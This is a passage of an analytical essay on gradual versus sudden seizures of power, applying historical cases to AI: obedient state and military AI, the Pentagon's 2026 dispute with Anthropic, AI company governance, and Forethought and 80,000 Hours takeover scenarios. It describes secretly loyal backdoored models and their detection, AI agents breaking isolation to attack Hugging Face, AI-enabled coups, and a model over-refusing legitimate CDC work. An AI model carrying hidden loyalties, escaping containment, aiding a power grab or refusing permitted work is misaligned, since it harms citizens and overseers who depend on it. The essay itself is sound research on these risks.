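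The English East India Company took much longer to gain control of Bengal, then a rich province of the declining Mughal empire. In 1717 the emperor allowed the Company to trade there without paying customs duties. In 1757 Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's troops, plotted with Mir Jafar, one of the generals of Bengal's ruler, and defeated the ruler at Plassey in a battle lasting less than a day. The Company put Mir Jafar on the throne, replaced him in 1760 and restored him in 1763.

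The East India Company won another military victory, and in 1765 the emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's revenue. In 1772 the Company took direct control of the administration, while a local prince kept the title of ruler. The takeover lasted 15 years if it began at Plassey, and 55 if it began with the trading privilege.

The East India Company was an outsider that took power in Bengal gradually, though it needed an army and at least two battles to do so. Plassey on its own looks like an ordinary coup with a foreign sponsor. But the Company didn't try to take all of the ruler's powers at once, and it could wait because the people who ran it were in London and its ships controlled the way in and out. From 1765 it also held a lawful power of the Mughal state, so it was no longer fully an outsider.

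A case in South Africa involved no army. A judicial commission led by Raymond Zondo reported in 2022 that the Gupta family, three brothers with interests in mining, computing and the media, had gained influence over state companies and senior appointments through President Jacob Zuma. Mcebisi Jonas, a former deputy finance minister, told the commission that one of the brothers had offered him the post of finance minister and 600 million rand. Zuma and the Guptas have denied wrongdoing.

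The Guptas seem to have mostly wanted contracts, so they may not have been trying to take control of the state. But their case shows how someone without office can use a president's lawful powers for years, and an AI company that a government depended on might do the same. This method depends on the president staying in office. Zuma resigned in February 2018, and the family's influence over the government soon ended.

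### Access to levers as a matter of degree

The strong form of the claim, that position determines strategy, had already failed. The slow outsiders count more heavily against the weak form than one more counterexample would, because several of them reached their position by small steps that appeared lawful. But most of those who did so had found a way to use the powers of office. Munir relied on parliament's votes, the Guptas on Zuma's appointments, and the Company, from 1765, on an imperial grant.

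That suggests revising the claim so that speed depends on access to legal levers. Holding the top office is usually the best way to get them, but people can also borrow, buy or inherit some. Ministers and vice presidents, who can be coup-makers under Powell and Thyne's definition, may have one or two useful levers. A president without a majority in congress may lack several.

| Who | Legal levers | Pressure or protection | How they moved |
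|---|---|---|---|
| Orbán, from 2010 | Nearly all | No pressing threat | Gradually |
| Bukele, 2020 | The presidency, few seats | No pressing threat | Suddenly |
| Bukele, from May 2021 | Nearly all | No pressing threat | Lawfully on its face, very fast at first |
| Castillo, 2022 | The presidency, hostile congress | Removal vote within hours | Suddenly |
| Turkish officers, 2016 | None | Probably expected dismissal | Suddenly |
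| Munir, 2024–2025 | Parliament's, on loan | Protected by the army's strength | Gradually |
| The Guptas | Zuma's, on loan | Protected by Zuma | Gradually |
| Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham | None | Protected by a front line | Gradually, then suddenly |

Access to the levers of power explains the pace of Bukele in 2020, Castillo, Munir and the Guptas better than office alone does. It doesn't explain Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, which had no such access and moved slowly for years. The table can't test the idea, though, because these cases helped to suggest it.

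The count of self-coups is a more serious problem for the rule. About three-quarters of the 148 attempts took place in autocracies, where leaders usually have more control over courts and parliaments than elected presidents do. If having control over institutions led people to take power gradually, autocrats should attempt self-coups less often than elected presidents. Some of the imbalance could be because there were more autocracies than democracies for much of the period. The count also doesn't show how many gradual attempts autocrats made.

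Autocrats may also have less reason to go slowly, because a dictator whose army is loyal and whose judges are afraid doesn't need small steps to get past them. In Zhu Qi's data, all seven leaders who declared themselves leader for life succeeded, and so did all eight who delayed or cancelled elections. Zhu Qi concludes that success depends less on how badly leaders break the rules than on whether they control the army, the courts and the legislature.

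If so, having more power doesn't always mean taking the rest more slowly. People with no levers of power usually have to move fast, people with some levers and strong opponents do best to go slowly, and people who already control almost everything can choose. Zhu Qi also found that leaders in personalist regimes, where power rests mainly with one person, were more likely to try to outstay their terms than leaders in regimes run by a dominant party. Autocracies therefore differ a good deal from one another, which a simple count of democracies and autocracies hides.

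### How the repair could become unfalsifiable

Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham is an exception to the rule under the original definition of levers, which includes only lawful powers, because it moved slowly without them. Since levers come in degrees, someone could also count the group's own courts and tax offices, Munir's soldiers, a company's money or a newspaper's readers. But "lever" would then mean anything that lets a person take their time, and the rule would be true by definition.

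Almost every president has a hostile court, a coming election or a rival in the army, so it is also easy to explain a sudden strike afterwards by saying that the leader faced a deadline. Orbán lost his two-thirds majority in 2015 and Chávez lost a referendum in 2007. If either had then sent soldiers into parliament, writers would now cite the loss as the obvious trigger.

Researchers can avoid both problems by measuring a person's powers and deadlines before looking at what the person did. They could give each person a point for each of six powers: choosing senior judges, passing ordinary laws, controlling the budget, directing prosecutors and tax offices, ruling by decree, and changing the constitution. Orbán in 2010 would score close to 6 and a colonel 0. Researchers should count a borrowed power only if evidence of the arrangement dates from before the takeover began, and a deadline only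 if it had a date, such as a scheduled impeachment vote or the end of a term.

The revised claim would then predict that, among elected presidents with no dated deadline, those who score 1 or 2 make sudden attempts more often than those who score 5 or 6. If both groups did so equally often, levers wouldn't explain much. The score would also have to predict better than office alone. If presidents moved slowly and colonels suddenly whatever their scores, the simpler original claim would be just as good.

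Nobody seems to have scored leaders and plotters this way. Borrowed powers would probably be the hardest part to score, because people who borrow a president's powers try to hide it. The Zondo commission had the power to summon witnesses and still took about four years to trace one family's arrangements.

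## What could a head of government do gradually with AI?

A president can openly ask for the state's AI systems to obey presidential orders. Heads of government instruct ministries every day, and many also command the armed forces, so the demand can look like ordinary management. A company executive who wanted the army's AI systems to obey the executive's orders would have to hide that aim.

Forethought uses the term "singular loyalty" for AI systems that openly obey one leader and put that leader's orders above the law and the institution. Davidson told Filan that a leader who is removing checks today relies on many officials and soldiers, who have moral limits and usually want a cause they can believe in. This makes it hard to grab power brazenly. He worries that such systems, if sufficiently capable, could do the same work with far fewer qualms.

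Apolte's model of officials deciding whether to follow a leader gives a rough idea of the effect of replacing officials with AI. Suppose an unlawful takeover needs the cooperation of 60 out of 100 officials. If obedient AI systems replace 50 of them, the leader needs only 10 of the remaining 50. Those 50 can also work this out, so refusing looks more pointless to them.

Obedient AI systems would help any leader get things done, so a leader's demand for them is weak evidence of a planned takeover. Opponents therefore face the same dilemma as Turkey's democrats did in 2010.

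Most presidents would publicly ask for AI systems that carry out lawful orders without arguing, rather than systems that break the law on command. The difference shows only when someone disputes whether an order is lawful, and by then the systems may already be in place.

### Obedient systems in the civil service

In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems will take over work throughout the executive branch. The systems will put the president's directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. The media protest and some officials resign, but the president goes ahead and the courts, under pressure, allow it, with each step in public view.

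Civil servants can delay an order they think is wrong, refuse it, or tell a journalist about it. Forethought is most concerned about losing this resistance in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

AI could also let a government use powers it already has but lacks the staff to use fully. Suppose a tax office has 100 investigators who each handle 20 cases a year. It can examine 2,000 people a year, which is too few to cover the opposition's 50,000 donors. If AI let each investigator handle 500 cases a year, the office could examine all of them. This wouldn't require a change in the law, and neither did the penalties that Hungary's audit office imposed before the 2018 election.

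A slower effect could come through taxes. Svolik linked executive takeovers to rich natural resources, and Forethought suggests that AI companies could become a similar source of revenue. A government funded mainly by taxes on a few such companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered.

Most of this is still some way off. After President Trump told US agencies in February 2026 to stop using one company's AI model, several did so within days. They could hardly have stopped so quickly if the model had replaced their staff.

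### What may a commander-in-chief order?

Davidson thinks US soldiers would be very unlikely to help a president seize power, because they are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. But he told Filan that if robots replaced soldiers, it might be completely legal under current law to program the robots to follow the president's instructions.

He has a reasonable case. The US constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and no statute clearly requires a machine to refuse an unlawful order. According to Forethought, today's military AI systems just follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law.

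The president's command has legal limits, though. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, although he said he needed the steel for the Korean War. Congress can make rules for the armed forces, so it could require military robots to refuse certain orders. An 1878 law bars soldiers from ordinary policing, but the Insurrection Act gives presidents a wide exception.

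So programming robots to obey the president could be lawful even if the president later gave them an unlawful order. Human soldiers provide a second legal check, because military law requires them to obey only lawful orders and can punish them for carrying out plainly unlawful ones.

Americans already disagree about how soldiers should use that second chance. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress recorded a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. Trump called the video seditious, and the White House replied that all his orders were lawful. Both sides accepted that soldiers need not obey unlawful orders, but they disagreed about whether the reminder encouraged troops to second-guess lawful ones.

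The risk of prosecution matters here too. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that this would protect a president who organised a military coup, which the majority dismissed as fear-mongering. Either way, the ruling doesn't cover the officers who would carry out the order, so they still have a reason to refuse. If robots carried it out instead, hardly anyone involved would be deterred by the threat of prison.

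Designing robots that refuse unlawful orders is also difficult. In Forethought's military scenario, the army buys robots in a hurry because a rival power is threatening war. The manufacturers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first. To do so, they would have to decide how much legal risk a robot should accept and what it should do when the president and a court disagree. Officers may reasonably fear that a robot which judges orders for itself will refuse a lawful one in battle.

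### The executive-coup scenario

The table lists the steps of Forethought's hypothetical executive coup in order, with a rough judgement of each step's legality under US law.

| Step | Lawful in the United States? |
|---|---|
| Puts all frontier AI development under a new agency, citing national security | Yes, if Congress passes a law for it |
| Gets exclusive personal access to its AI workforce | Probably, as few rules cover this |
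| Uses it to win landslide elections | Persuading voters is lawful, but spending public money on a campaign generally isn't |
| Surveils the population | Partly, since agencies need warrants for some data but can buy a lot of it |
| Takes opponents to court selectively | Each case may be lawful. Choosing targets for their politics isn't, but is hard to prove |
| Stages a cyberattack and blames a foreign power | No |
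| Invokes emergency powers | Lawful on its face, but based on a lie |
| Dissolves the legislature and replaces it | No |

Only the staged cyberattack and the dissolution of the legislature are plainly unlawful, and they come late in the story.

The staged attack doesn't fit the argument that an incumbent can act openly, because it works only if nobody finds out who did it. Staging one would normally take a team, any of whom might talk. A leader with exclusive access to capable AI might need almost no help. The leader could also wait for a real emergency instead, as Orbán did with the pandemic.

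The landslides are probably the least convincing part of the story. They depend on the leader's party having much better AI than its rivals, which is why the story begins by putting all development under one agency. As long as several companies sell similar models, the opposition can buy good advice too.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government gets most of its AI from private companies, so it has to buy obedience, negotiate for it or compel it. In 2026 the US government tried all three with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

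In autumn 2025, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) told Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

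On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The judge later pointed out that the same company could hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

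Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

The government's main reason was democratic. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said decisions about them belonged to the commander-in-chief and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". The objection is serious even for people who like both of Anthropic's limits, because another company might set worse ones.

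Emil Michael, an under secretary, added a security argument when he wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and that the department would depend on a "black box" run by a hostile company. He also said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it for permission whenever they needed an exception to one of its limits.

Two courts have ruled on the dispute and reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and exceeded its powers by telling contractors to boycott the company. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic could reach or change Claude once the military had installed it, but she accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers.

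On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2–1 to uphold the department's separate decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

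If both rulings stand, the government can drop a supplier that insists on limits, but it can't make everyone who works with the military do the same. Even Anthropic's side accepted the first part, arguing at a hearing that the department could just stop buying Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

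### Early access and export controls, June and July 2026

The US government also gained influence over which models companies release. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on the security of such models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, he told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered.

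The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the US lead in AI. The order expressly bars using its section on new models to create a mandatory licence.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic disabled both. The government didn't publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said the concern was that users could bypass the models' safety controls. It described the bypasses as minor and said other companies' models had them too.

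The order probably rested on a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets officials privately tell a company that it needs a licence. They have often used this power for chip shipments to China, but never so broadly. A government can use an existing law instead of asking for a new one, as Modi's party did in India.

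Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had withdrawn the controls after officials reviewed "diversion risks", the risk of the models reaching the wrong users. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners until officials reportedly approved a broad launch in July.

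Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a request is hardly voluntary when a company has just seen what happened to its rival. He imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also criticizes the action against Anthropic, calling it arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold.

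Officials finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, still listed as unresolved which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

These events are good evidence that a government has ways to pressure AI developers, but poor evidence that anyone was using them to take power. Models that can find security holes are a real problem for any government, and this one lifted its controls within three weeks. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The finding of retaliation against a critic in the military case is more worrying, because gradual takeovers usually involve punishing critics, though many leaders who never attempt a takeover do this too.

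The free-market James Madison Institute shares the concern, so party politics doesn't fully explain it. The institute warned that a regulatory "choke point" designed with good intentions would become a tool of political power for a later administration.

### What limits a government's use of AI

Courts can stop some of this, but only when somebody sues, and OpenAI chose to cooperate. Secrecy makes suing harder. According to Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group Protect Democracy went to court in September just to learn what the framework contains. Courts can also rule late. US agencies began dropping Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the district court gave its final judgment six months later.

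Another Just Security article, about the June order, argues that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing unless a statute supported it. That may well be true of a formal licence, but the export control action had much the same effect on Anthropic for 19 days without the government having to call it a licence.

The US Congress could set clear rules, and members have introduced bills to restrict dangerous models. So far the lack of a law seems to have left the executive with more discretion. Just Security's article on the export controls suggests that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no choice but to send private orders to individual companies. A law could give the department a better tool and require it to publish its reasons and accept review by a judge.

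Suppliers' terms of use can be hard to enforce. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do or shut the model down. This lack of access helped Anthropic in court, because it undercut the fear of sabotage, but it also meant that nothing technical would have stopped the department from ignoring the limits.

A model trained to refuse certain requests can do so without its maker monitoring how it is used. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, presumably ones about dangerous diseases. Anthropic rightly worked with the agency to fix this, since studying diseases is the agency's job. The case suggests that trained refusals can obstruct a government, and that suppliers will loosen them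 when an official has a good reason.

If a supplier won't relax its AI model's refusals, a government could take an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and retrain it to obey. The government would not need permission to do this. Trump's August AI framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### Could an incumbent remove the safeguards?

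Forethought proposes that state AI systems follow the law and not serve a political party, that armies buy AI from several independent providers, and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking power.

A ban on using AI for partisan purposes is easy to justify but hard to enforce. Using AI to write a speech for the governing party is clearly partisan, but using it to decide which regions get new hospitals first could be good planning or a way of rewarding loyal voters. The Hatch Act, which restricts campaigning by US federal employees, exempts the president and vice president.

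Whoever enforces the ban also needs protection from the leader. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. In September a judge found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued. Logs of how officials use AI would help only if someone outside the executive, such as a committee with opposition members, could read them.

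Forethought recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers, mainly so that no company can control an army through hidden loyalties in its systems. This works less well against an incumbent, because a government with several suppliers can drop any that refuses a request. In the dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of whom had raised the same concerns. OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon within about a day of Anthropic's exclusion.

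If all AI companies wrote the same limits into their contracts, a government couldn't escape them by switching suppliers. The companies would have to agree on those limits, though, and they compete for the same contracts. A law could require the limits instead, which would also answer Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives. But a leader who controls the legislature could repeal it.

Under divided command, several people have to approve an important order. Suppose three officers must approve, and each has a 20 percent chance of agreeing to an unlawful order. If they decide independently, all three agree less than 1 percent of the time (0.2³). But if the president can dismiss anyone who refuses and try a replacement with the same 20 percent chance, it takes five candidates on average to fill each post with someone who agrees, or about 12 dismissals across the three posts.

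Twelve dismissals would be hard to hide. In October 1973, only two officials, the attorney general and his deputy, refused President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and the third official in line carried it out. The public reaction was still so strong that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August. A patient leader would avoid such a reaction by choosing loyal officers over several years, before needing them for anything unlawful. Requiring the legislature to approve the appointments, or giving a judge one of the vetoes, would make it harder to fill the posts with loyalists.

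Davidson told Filan that a tenth of a military's AI systems may be enough to seize power, as a tenth of an army can be, if the other 90 percent do nothing in a crisis. This should be true whether the 10 percent obey a plotter secretly or the president openly. Robots that stand down when the law is unclear would therefore help whoever is taking over, even if standing down seems cautious. But robots that step in to stop a coup would have to decide for themselves who the lawful government is, which is also dangerous. Forethought suggests an emergency off-switch under human control. This helps if people outside the president's chain of command hold it. Otherwise, an incumbent could use it to disable loyal forces.

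Forethought gives some reasons to build safeguards even if a leader could remove them. Some safeguards benefit other powerful people, who may defend them. Safeguards that are cheap and cause little delay are harder to argue against. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would never set out to dismantle a protection but might use an obedient army if they already had one.

The first of these reasons doesn't always hold. In Hungary, Fidesz had the votes to change almost any rule. The last reason seems stronger, and it implies that the most important decisions come early, when a government first writes the instructions for its systems and decides whose orders they follow. Those decisions will probably look like routine procurement. The leader requesting the systems may have no plan to misuse them, but a successor would inherit them.

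## Where do AI company leaders and their staff stand?

The chief executive of an AI company is an incumbent within the company but an outsider to government. They can lawfully hire and dismiss people, allocate computing power and decide who may use the newest models, and any of these decisions can weaken someone who might object. But they can't appoint a judge, declare an emergency or command a soldier. In June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic disable two of its best models.

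If position shapes strategy, company leaders would likely move slowly and openly to gain more control of their own firm, but would likely have to act suddenly or secretly to gain power over the state.

### OpenAI's board crisis, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal authority to do this. It was the board of the nonprofit that controlled the business, so investors had no vote.

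Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. One of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman signed it too. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors needed staff to carry out their orders. If the staff had left, the board would have controlled a famous name and some models, with nobody to improve them. But the letter doesn't prove that 700 people thought the board was wrong. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Signing also became safer as more people signed, much as soldiers in Singh's account of coups join the side that seems to be winning.

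The board acted lawfully and suddenly, like the Peruvian congress that removed President Vizcarra. It told hardly anyone beforehand, which gave Altman no time to organise but also left the directors with no allies. Their failure strengthened Altman, as failed coups often strengthen presidents. An independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, but people still dispute what happened, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

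The staff were able to decide the outcome because OpenAI needed them. Forethought expects AI systems could eventually do most of the work at a company like OpenAI. A walkout would then no longer be a threat, and a dispute between a board and a chief executive might depend on whose orders the systems followed.

### Who controls the companies now?

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of it. OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that only the Foundation's board may appoint the company's directors, and that the board may also remove them. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation can keep these powers even if it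 sells its stake, because they come with a special share.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, says that others besides the Foundation can remove directors. That could matter if the directors ever opposed Altman again.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging, but saw no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and its members work part-time.

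Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. When the new structure took effect, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the directors on both boards as largely deferring to Altman. Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

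Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six other people hold 50.1 percent of the votes through one special share, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, so the other shareholders can't outvote them on general matters. But a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, appoints and can remove four of the seven directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The founders control the choice of the other three.

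Amodei is therefore well protected against shareholders, but less so against the trustees. The founders helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing so few people for such an important job was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also hadn't seen any explicit rule letting the board decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

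Neither company has yet had a fight like the one in 2023 under its present rules. The legal scholar Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is part of an ordinary for-profit corporation, all ultimately put financial interests first. Anthropic does face financial pressure, with an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A chief executive who can keep raising money is hard to dismiss, whatever the company's rules are.

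It is less clear whether company leaders are weakening the checks on them step by step, as some presidents do. OpenAI's restructuring strengthened one check by giving the safety committee an explicit power to halt releases. But in May 2026 the company published a new Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework, which remains in force. The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the new one mostly covers models it deploys externally. Breaking the new one can lead to penalties under California law.

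This could be the start of a retreat from the older promises, or lawyers may be promising no more than the law requires. Outsiders can't be sure which, just as voters can't be sure why a president has changed an election law.

### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means a few people control AI capabilities much stronger than anyone else's. Company leaders get a form of it by default, because every model exists inside the company before anyone else can use it. Davidson told Filan that a president would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get the same access.

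In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

Models whose weights anyone can download and run limit this advantage somewhat. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the best of them was about three months behind the best public closed models. In cybersecurity, which would matter more in a power grab, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Neither figure includes unreleased models, so company leaders' lead over everyone else is probably larger.

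An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some idea of what models can do while a company is still testing them. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, running code on its servers and copying several private code repositories. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

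A company can have exclusive access to powerful models without controlling them well. Anyone who tried to seize power with such models would be relying on systems that their makers had failed to contain.

A lead of a few months could also come to matter more. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives an example in which better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same performance to a third each year. A three-month lead then makes a company's algorithms about 1.3 times as efficient as its rivals' (3^0.25). If AI researchers raised the improvement from threefold to ninefold a year, a three-month lead would make them about 1.7 times as efficient (9^0.25), and a six-month lead 3 times. This assumes that the rivals speed up too and stay the same number of months behind. If they don't, the gap grows faster.

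Progress of this kind comes from software, so it wouldn't require new data centres that outsiders could notice.

Access could also narrow within a company. Many employees can now use their company's newest models, but Forethought expects companies to restrict this as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive could ask to be exempt from the restrictions and from monitoring, perhaps arguing that this would save time or reduce legal risk. The exemption would look like an ordinary management decision, and employees would find it hard to oppose.

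Competition is the main reason not to exaggerate this. At least two companies hold strong unreleased models, so neither has fully exclusive access to models that strong. A chief executive whose models are a few weeks ahead of a rival's has a commercial advantage, but probably couldn't outmanoeuvre a government that the rival was willing to help.

### Why a company's hidden loyalties could be discovered

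Unlike a president, a chief executive couldn't openly ask for military AI systems that obey one person. The systems would have to be secretly loyal to that person while appearing to serve the army.

Davidson told Filan that a company that built a secret loyalty into a model might have to keep it hidden for years. Someone could invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and expose the loyalty. Employees with better tools might find it sooner, and training records might also reveal it. The company couldn't know in advance what its customers would test for.

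Suppose the chance of discovery is 5 percent in the first year and rises by five percentage points each year as tests improve. The loyalty would then have about a 44 percent chance of staying hidden for five years (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75). A plotter would want to use it as soon as possible, but armies take years to adopt new equipment, and until they do, the plotter would have little equipment to use it on.

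In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might object. Forethought's main concern is what happens when AI systems do that work.

In one of its scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits too, but managers successfully argue that these would hurt productivity. The system will therefore help with unethical but legal tasks, which could include giving the next generation of systems a hidden loyalty. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to systems the army buys.

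The chief executive in this story behaves like an incumbent inside the company and like a plotter outside it. The executive has a business reason to demand obedient engineering systems and does so openly, keeping only their later use secret.

Davidson sees another obstacle. A general-purpose model probably wouldn't control drones and robots directly. Armies would use hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways. A company whose model helped design them would have to make sure it ultimately controlled them all, while contractors and military security staff, already worried about foreign spies, checked the designs. Davidson doesn't know whether a company could do this, and thinks it may be very hard to predict.

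Filan raised a different objection, that a company able to build an AI system with a hidden loyalty should worry that the system has hidden goals of its own. Even if the company's leaders were 95 percent sure that it didn't, they would be taking a 1 in 20 risk of handing power to the AI, and they have less reason to take that risk because their lives are already comfortable.

Davidson replied that a company willing to sell the system has already accepted most of that risk, and that teaching it loyalty needn't add much more. But he conceded that plotters would want their system to spread through the military faster than it otherwise would, and that leaders who feared losing control might hold back. The Hugging Face attack, which happened after this conversation, gives such leaders more reason to fear this.

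Davidson sees considerations on both sides and doesn't conclude that presidents are more dangerous than company leaders. Presidents have the advantage of not needing to hide an AI's loyalty to them, but company leaders don't have to fight for access to AI.

### A sudden path and a gradual one

Forethought describes how a company might seize power by building its own armed force. The company automates AI research, replaces its own employees and invents years' worth of technology in months. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. The government then tries to break it up as a monopoly. The chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. The drones neutralise key military and government officials, and he declares himself acting head of state.

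Only the end of this is sudden. Before the drones, the company is just growing as a business, though very fast. It turns to force when the government threatens to take away what it has built. Prigozhin marched on Moscow under a similar threat.

Secrecy would be hard to maintain in some respects, because factories need land and electricity, and a government worried enough to break up the company would presumably be watching it. But Forethought argues that robots could do the work without any human employees who might inform the authorities. It therefore wants governments to supervise factories according to what they could produce, since a plant that makes delivery drones could perhaps switch quickly to weapons.

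*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a slower route in a scenario where a fictional US company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029. The government fears that China will overtake the US, so it puts all US AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

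By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power for US AI systems. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would lead to collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could take control of the council outright, but they don't need to, because their systems already shape every major decision.

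Apex fits the idea that how quickly a group takes power depends on its access to the state's lawful powers. Once it has council seats, it shares in those powers and is partly an incumbent, as the East India Company became in Bengal. Because nobody is about to take those powers away, Apex can wait.

The story relies on both the government's dependence and a hidden bias towards Apex in the council's AI systems, which all run on Apex's technology. Without that bias, the president might have asked another company's AI for a second opinion on the merger and gone ahead. Apex therefore has to keep a secret for years, as in Davidson's account. Biased advice may be easier to hide than a disloyal army, though, because an overly gloomy forecast could simply be a mistake.

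The time a government would need to replace a supplier is a rough measure of its dependence on that supplier. US agencies that used Claude in early 2026 would have needed between a few days and six months. A threat to withdraw the service would be much more serious if replacing it took several years.

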